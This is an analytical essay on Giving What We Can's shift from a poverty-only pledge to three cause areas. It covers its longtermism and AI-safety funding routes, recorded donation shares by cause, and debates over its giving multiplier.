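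The evidence from 2014 on whether GWWC hid its interest in existential risk is mixed. GWWC debated the new pledge in public and already listed MIRI on its home page, which an organisation hiding that interest would be unlikely to do. But Gleiberman counts the Effective Altruism Forum, where the debate took place, among the movement's inward-facing spaces, and GWWC still used a slogan inviting visitors to join the fight against poverty. GWWC also seems not to have announced the earlier change that let members fund work on existential risk. On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Gleiberman's. Several of the people who built GWWC took existential risk seriously from early on, and some of their associates preferred to play it down in public, but this doesn't make GWWC's work on poverty a pretence.

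### Did Ord's move cause GWWC's?

Ord was in a position to influence GWWC. In 2012 he launched its parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, with MacAskill, Beckstead and Hutchinson, who wrote the 2014 proposal. He was also writing about existential risk for the government's scientific adviser in the year the pledge changed.

But the timing makes it hard to attribute GWWC's change simply to Ord's move. Ord had been discussing existential risk since 2003, yet GWWC asked members only to fight poverty for its first four years. *The Precipice* came out more than five years after the new pledge, so the book can't explain it. Hutchinson also gave other reasons for the change, and the change mattered most to people who wanted to help animals, since donors concerned about extinction could already take the pledge. If GWWC had mainly wanted to make room for Ord's new priority, it would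 have had little need to change the text again.

Ord does not claim to have caused the change. In the introduction to *The Precipice*, he writes that he pledged to help people in poverty and founded GWWC for those who wanted to join him. He then describes its members pledging money to charities "working on the most important causes", without mentioning that the pledge had changed. Most likely, Ord and GWWC were both influenced by the same small group of people, who believed in comparing causes by how much good a donation could do. Ord may well have spoken in favour of the new pledge, but showing whether his view was decisive would require minutes or letters from 2013 and 2014.

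## Recommendations, funds and donations since 2015

After Giving What We Can opened its pledge to every cause, it continued to recommend only global health charities. In 2016 it admitted that this might look surprising, since it described itself as "fundamentally cause neutral". Its website and talks were also mostly about global poverty.

GWWC explained that acting impartially differs from valuing everything. Its example was a donor who supports a campaign for gay marriage in Church of England churches because their sibling cannot marry in the family's parish church. If the donor knows that the money would help people more elsewhere, they are not choosing neutrally. Two donors who choose neutrally can still disagree about whose welfare matters. Someone who gives little weight to animals, or to people who do not yet exist, could compare every charity with an open mind and choose to fund malaria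 nets.

This shows that a neutral donor might agree with GWWC's list, but it doesn't explain why GWWC recommended only health charities. In the same statement, GWWC said that it wanted everyone, including animals, to be happy and free, and that some of its members cared about people in the far future as much as people alive today. A better explanation is its 2014 promise to keep its own research focused on poverty.

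### Three cause areas

By July 2021, GWWC's newsletter had sections on animal welfare and the long-term future as well as global health (Giving What We Can, 2021). On 11 August 2022, GWWC launched a fund for the long-term future with Longview Philanthropy, a firm that advises major donors. Its first recommendations for the long-term future therefore came sometime between 2016 and the summer of 2022.

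Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* that they had timed the launch to give readers of MacAskill's forthcoming *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism, something practical to do. The likely grantees they named included two that work on AI: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep advanced systems under control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches policy. Donors could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund, run by a separate organisation, EA Funds, but it mostly made small and medium-sized grants to individuals and new projects. The new fund would prefer organisations whose work made sense to people who knew little about the field.

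Some readers doubted this criterion. Nuño Sempere, who writes about forecasting, suspected that the best opportunities were often hard to explain to outsiders, so the fund would miss them. Another commenter replied that skilled grantmakers would still recognise such projects and could pass them on to other funders. Someone from EA Funds added that obscure but excellent projects already had two good funding sources, the Long-Term Future Fund and a programme paid for by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Townsend conceded that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might achieve more per dollar, but thought the new fund would increase total giving and that some organisations would prefer many small donors to one large one. FTX collapsed three months later, which weakened the argument that obscure projects had enough funding.

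The launch post compared the fund to GiveWell, which moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and described similar growth as the best-case hope. The fund remained far smaller. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 people contributed over four years and the fund granted just over $3.5 million.

In 2023 Giving What We Can changed how it chose its recommendations. It does not assess individual charities, and had relied on evaluators and grantmakers it trusted. That year it began investigating those evaluators, and recommending only funds and charities backed by the ones it had investigated. This created a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can also wrote the Longtermism Fund's grant reports and public updates. It gave up that role in November 2023 so that it could judge the fund more impartially. Longview took full responsibility for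 the fund, which then became the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Giving What We Can recommended the renamed fund after finding that Longview had solid processes for choosing grants, though it noted that it had limited time and access to information. Under the new approach, Giving What We Can stopped recommending climate charities because it had not yet investigated any evaluators in that field.

GWWC's stated mission has changed too. Its evaluation of 2020–2022 described the aim as making effective giving a cultural norm. In June 2025, GWWC researcher Aidan Whitfield described a larger goal in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, writing that GWWC was working towards "a world without preventable suffering or existential risk". GWWC now recommends giving in three cause areas: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks. It runs a pooled fund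 for each, and donors who cannot decide can split a gift between all three.

Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) recommendations are still spread unevenly across causes. GWWC's *Best Charities* lists six charities and funds in global health and two funds in animal welfare, but currently no outside fund for catastrophic risks. GWWC's *Donation platform* puts the total at nine recommendations, so the ninth is presumably GWWC's own pooled fund. The platform also accepts donations to 12 other programmes on catastrophic risks that GWWC has not recommended.

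### How donations reach work on AI

GWWC created the Risks and Resilience Fund, its pooled fund for catastrophic risks, in November 2023. GWWC distributes the donations every few months. Until 2026, they almost always went to the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers then chose which projects to support, including work on AI.

In the first round GWWC divided £15,807 and $111,248 equally between the two. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* gives examples of what the Long-Term Future Fund had recently paid for:

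- $62,150 to Yoav Tzfati, to test a way of supervising AI called debate, in which models argue against each other, on simple maths problems.
- $6,000 to Alfie Lamerton, for a one-month review of research on how models learn from examples in their instructions, and what this means for AI safety.
- $27,450 to a former chief technology officer of a biosecurity start-up, for three months of research into new areas such as whether digital minds could be sentient.

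These grants show what kind of work the fund supported, but GWWC's donors did not necessarily pay for them, because the managers had made the grants before the first transfer arrived. GWWC also mentions a grant it made on Longview's recommendation to METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, but does not give the amount.

Each of the two funds received $619,456, £174,895 and €61,088 in the payments it lists from October 2024 to July 2026. The payments varied from month to month, but the two funds' totals are exactly the same. An equal split made sense because GWWC had no view on which fund did more good per dollar. At $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, the two together received about $1.8 million, or roughly $1 million a year. GWWC's donors and pledgers record about $80 million a year, so a little over 1% of that went through this fund, though people can also support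 AI work in other ways.

Both recipients are now closing. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope, so GWWC does not think its old evaluation still applies. Longview Philanthropy is closing its fund because it concluded that a public fund covering several causes took too much attention away from advising major donors. Donors who can give more than $100,000 can still use Longview's private funds, including one for AI, but most pledgers give far less.

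According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, GWWC approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation. GWWC planned to finish that evaluation by December 2026 and to evaluate others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. Money that arrived before October 2026 will go into the old funds' final grant rounds. GWWC will probably hold at least part of what has arrived since then until the 2027 evaluations are done. If none of the candidates is good enough, GWWC's researchers expect to choose projects themselves with expert advice.

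Holding the money is consistent with GWWC's standards, but it leaves donors without a recommended way to fund AI safety quickly. It also weakens GWWC's 2026 appeal, *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, which lists unsafe AI first among the dangers and tells donors that GWWC's researchers have vetted the best options.

### Where the money went

Health has remained the largest cause by far. For 2020–2022, Giving What We Can reported that nearly 60% of recorded donations went to improving human wellbeing, slightly under 10% to animal welfare, and slightly over 10% to "creating a better future", its label at the time for work on the long-term future. It classified the remaining 20% or so as unknown or multiple causes, some or all of which may also have gone to the long-term future, so the true share for that cause is between about 10% and 30%.

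Even the lower figure is a large change since 2014, when MIRI, the AI risk group, ranked almost last by the amount members had given. But the shares are of money given, and fewer than 1% of donors gave half of it, so a few dozen people changing their minds could shift the shares noticeably.

For 2023–2024, Whitfield divided donations into five areas, adding climate change and movement building to the three that GWWC recommends. He charted the dollar amounts but did not state the shares in the text. To make the charts, GWWC sorted the largest recipients by hand and took a random sample of the smaller ones. It left out money given to unspecified recipients or donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors give to charities later), and assumed that this money would follow the same pattern as the rest.

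It also left out some of its largest donors, which matters more. One of them gave $10 million to the Giving Green Fund, which supports climate work, and Whitfield noted that including this gift would change the results dramatically. Giving What We Can counted $23.5 million in donations from people without a pledge in those two years, after excluding anyone who gave more than about $140,000 in a year. If the climate gift were added, it would make up 30% of the combined total. Excluding the largest donors makes the charts more representative of typical donors but less accurate about where all the money went.

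*GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, June 2026) links to a sheet that sorts the recipients of pledge donations to assess giving by cause. The summary does not report each cause's share of donations.

All these figures cover only donations that GWWC can see. Pledgers do not have to report what they give, and Giving What We Can's *Strengthening foundations & accelerating growth* (2026) says that GWWC can directly see the giving of only about 30% of them. Reporting drops quickly after people join. GWWC fitted a curve to data on pledgers who joined from 2013 onwards, which estimates the share recording any donation after *t* years as 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*. That gives 59% in the first year, 44% a year later and 29% after five years.

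GWWC has weak evidence that many pledgers who do not report donations are not keeping the pledge, and weaker evidence that many are. Those who do give may favour different causes from those who report. The published shares are therefore reasonable estimates for recorded donations, but nobody knows how well they describe all pledgers.

### Impartiality and the giving multiplier

GWWC measures its performance with a giving multiplier, the number of dollars it causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. It estimated 30x for 2020–2022, 6x for 2023–2024 and 7x for 2025. Whitfield attributed the fall mainly to higher costs and slower growth in pledges, and partly to changes in method. The 2025 figure is $16 million of value for charities divided by $2.3 million of costs.

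To calculate its multiplier, GWWC sorts recipients into those it considers highly effective and all others. A dollar for malaria nets then counts the same as a dollar for AI safety, provided both recipients qualify. In September 2026, Vasco Grilo, a pledger who has often analysed GWWC's figures, said he thought GWWC should keep expanding until its last dollar of spending raised only about one more dollar for charity. Another commenter asked why GWWC would want a higher multiplier. Whitfield replied that GWWC aims for at least 5x partly because it counts all effective charities as equal, in part to be "somewhat worldview/cause neutral", so anyone who holds a particular worldview should regard the true multiplier as lower.

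Grilo objected to the word "neutral". He wrote that people usually use it to mean choosing causes by an impartial estimate of how much good they do, and that such an estimate might show one cause to be far better than another. Counting all effective donations equally is closer to what the researcher Stefan Schubert calls cause-agnosticism, which means being uncertain how causes compare.

He was right about the usual meaning, which is also the one GWWC gave in 2016. A person can be completely impartial and still conclude that every dollar should go to AI safety. GWWC now goes further than impartiality by declining to rank its causes. In its evaluation of 2020–2022, it wrote that it generally did not prioritise any of them over the others. This may be because it is uncertain, but it could also have an opinion about the best cause and still leave the decision to donors. It tells them that the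 choice depends on judgement calls that vary with their worldview.

For a donor who thinks that only work on the long-term future matters, the 30x multiplier falls to about 3x (30 × 0.10), because about 10% of recorded donations in 2020–2022 went to that work. The table shows the same calculation for the other causes, and what the results would be for 2025 if the shares had stayed the same.

| The only donations that count | Share, 2020–2022 | Multiplier, 2020–2022 (30x overall) | Multiplier, 2025 (7x overall) |
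|---|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | About 60% | 18x | 4.2x |
| Animal welfare | About 10% | 3x | 0.7x |
| Creating a better future | About 10% | 3x | 0.7x |

The calculation assumes that the donations GWWC caused were divided between causes like all recorded donations. It assumes the same of future gifts, because much of the 30x came from money that new pledgers had yet to give. It also assumes that the same share of the money in each cause went to effective charities. It counts none of the 20% in unknown or multiple causes. If that money was divided like the rest, 3x would become about 3.8x.

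At 0.7x, the donor would do better to give directly to the cause than to fund GWWC. At 7x, the donor breaks even if the cause receives about 14% of the money. At GWWC's target of 5x, the donor breaks even if the cause receives 20%, which is equivalent to the 1x that Grilo recommended. But these multipliers are averages over all of GWWC's spending, and an extra dollar may achieve more or less. They also leave out indirect effects, such as a pledger introducing friends to effective giving.

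A commenter on an earlier analysis by Grilo suggested that supporters of each cause could share GWWC's costs in proportion to the donations it receives. If people concerned about the long-term future paid 10% of the costs and their cause received 10% of the donations, they would get the full 7x.

### Should other donations count at all?

In 2023 Grilo followed that earlier analysis with his own estimate of the multiplier for 2020–2022, counting only donations to creating a better future. He divided the money in unknown or multiple causes in proportion to the rest, which put the share going to creating a better future at 13.3%. He thought donations to health and animal welfare were about as likely to do harm as good once all their effects were included. Saving people's lives increases the population, for example, which affects farmed and wild animals and the long-term future in ways that nobody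 has studied much. He added that he would have got similar results by valuing a dollar for the future at 100 times a dollar for the other causes, because including those causes at that ratio raises the multiplier by only about 7%.

Grilo's best estimate was 12x, with a range from 0.8x to 19x. This is higher than the 3x above mainly because he assumed that each pledger would keep giving at their past rate until they were 65, and discounted future donations by only about 0.2% a year, whereas GWWC used about 3.5%. He derived his rate from Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century. GWWC has since found that pledgers' average donations fall over time, so 12x is probably too high.

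A GWWC researcher replied that it did not make sense to count only longtermist donations. GWWC's view was closer to what the foundation Open Philanthropy calls worldview diversification, or dividing money between several plausible moral outlooks. Another critic called the exclusion irrational, because it was unclear whether anyone could make progress on problems such as AI safety and nuclear war, let alone whether existing charities were doing so. The same critic thought it was hopeless to try to predict the distant effects of a malaria net, and that analysts were right to concentrate on what they could know.

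Grilo answered with an example in which saving a life has a reliable benefit of 1 unit, and its other effects are equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000. The expected value is still +1, but a little new evidence could make it a large positive or negative number, so he thought people should study those effects before calling the donation robustly good. He agreed that the results of longtermist work were even more uncertain, but argued that people in that field put much more effort into checking that their work was likely to help.

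The example is a good argument for more research, but not for valuing health donations at zero, because even in the example their expected value is positive. The same doubt applies to longtermist work, which could backfire in ways just as hard to foresee. Grilo's approach makes most sense for someone who already believes, for other reasons, that reducing catastrophic risk does around 100 times as much good per dollar. Even he thought it was probably good for GWWC to recruit more pledgers, since he saw some of their donations as beneficial and none as clearly harmful.
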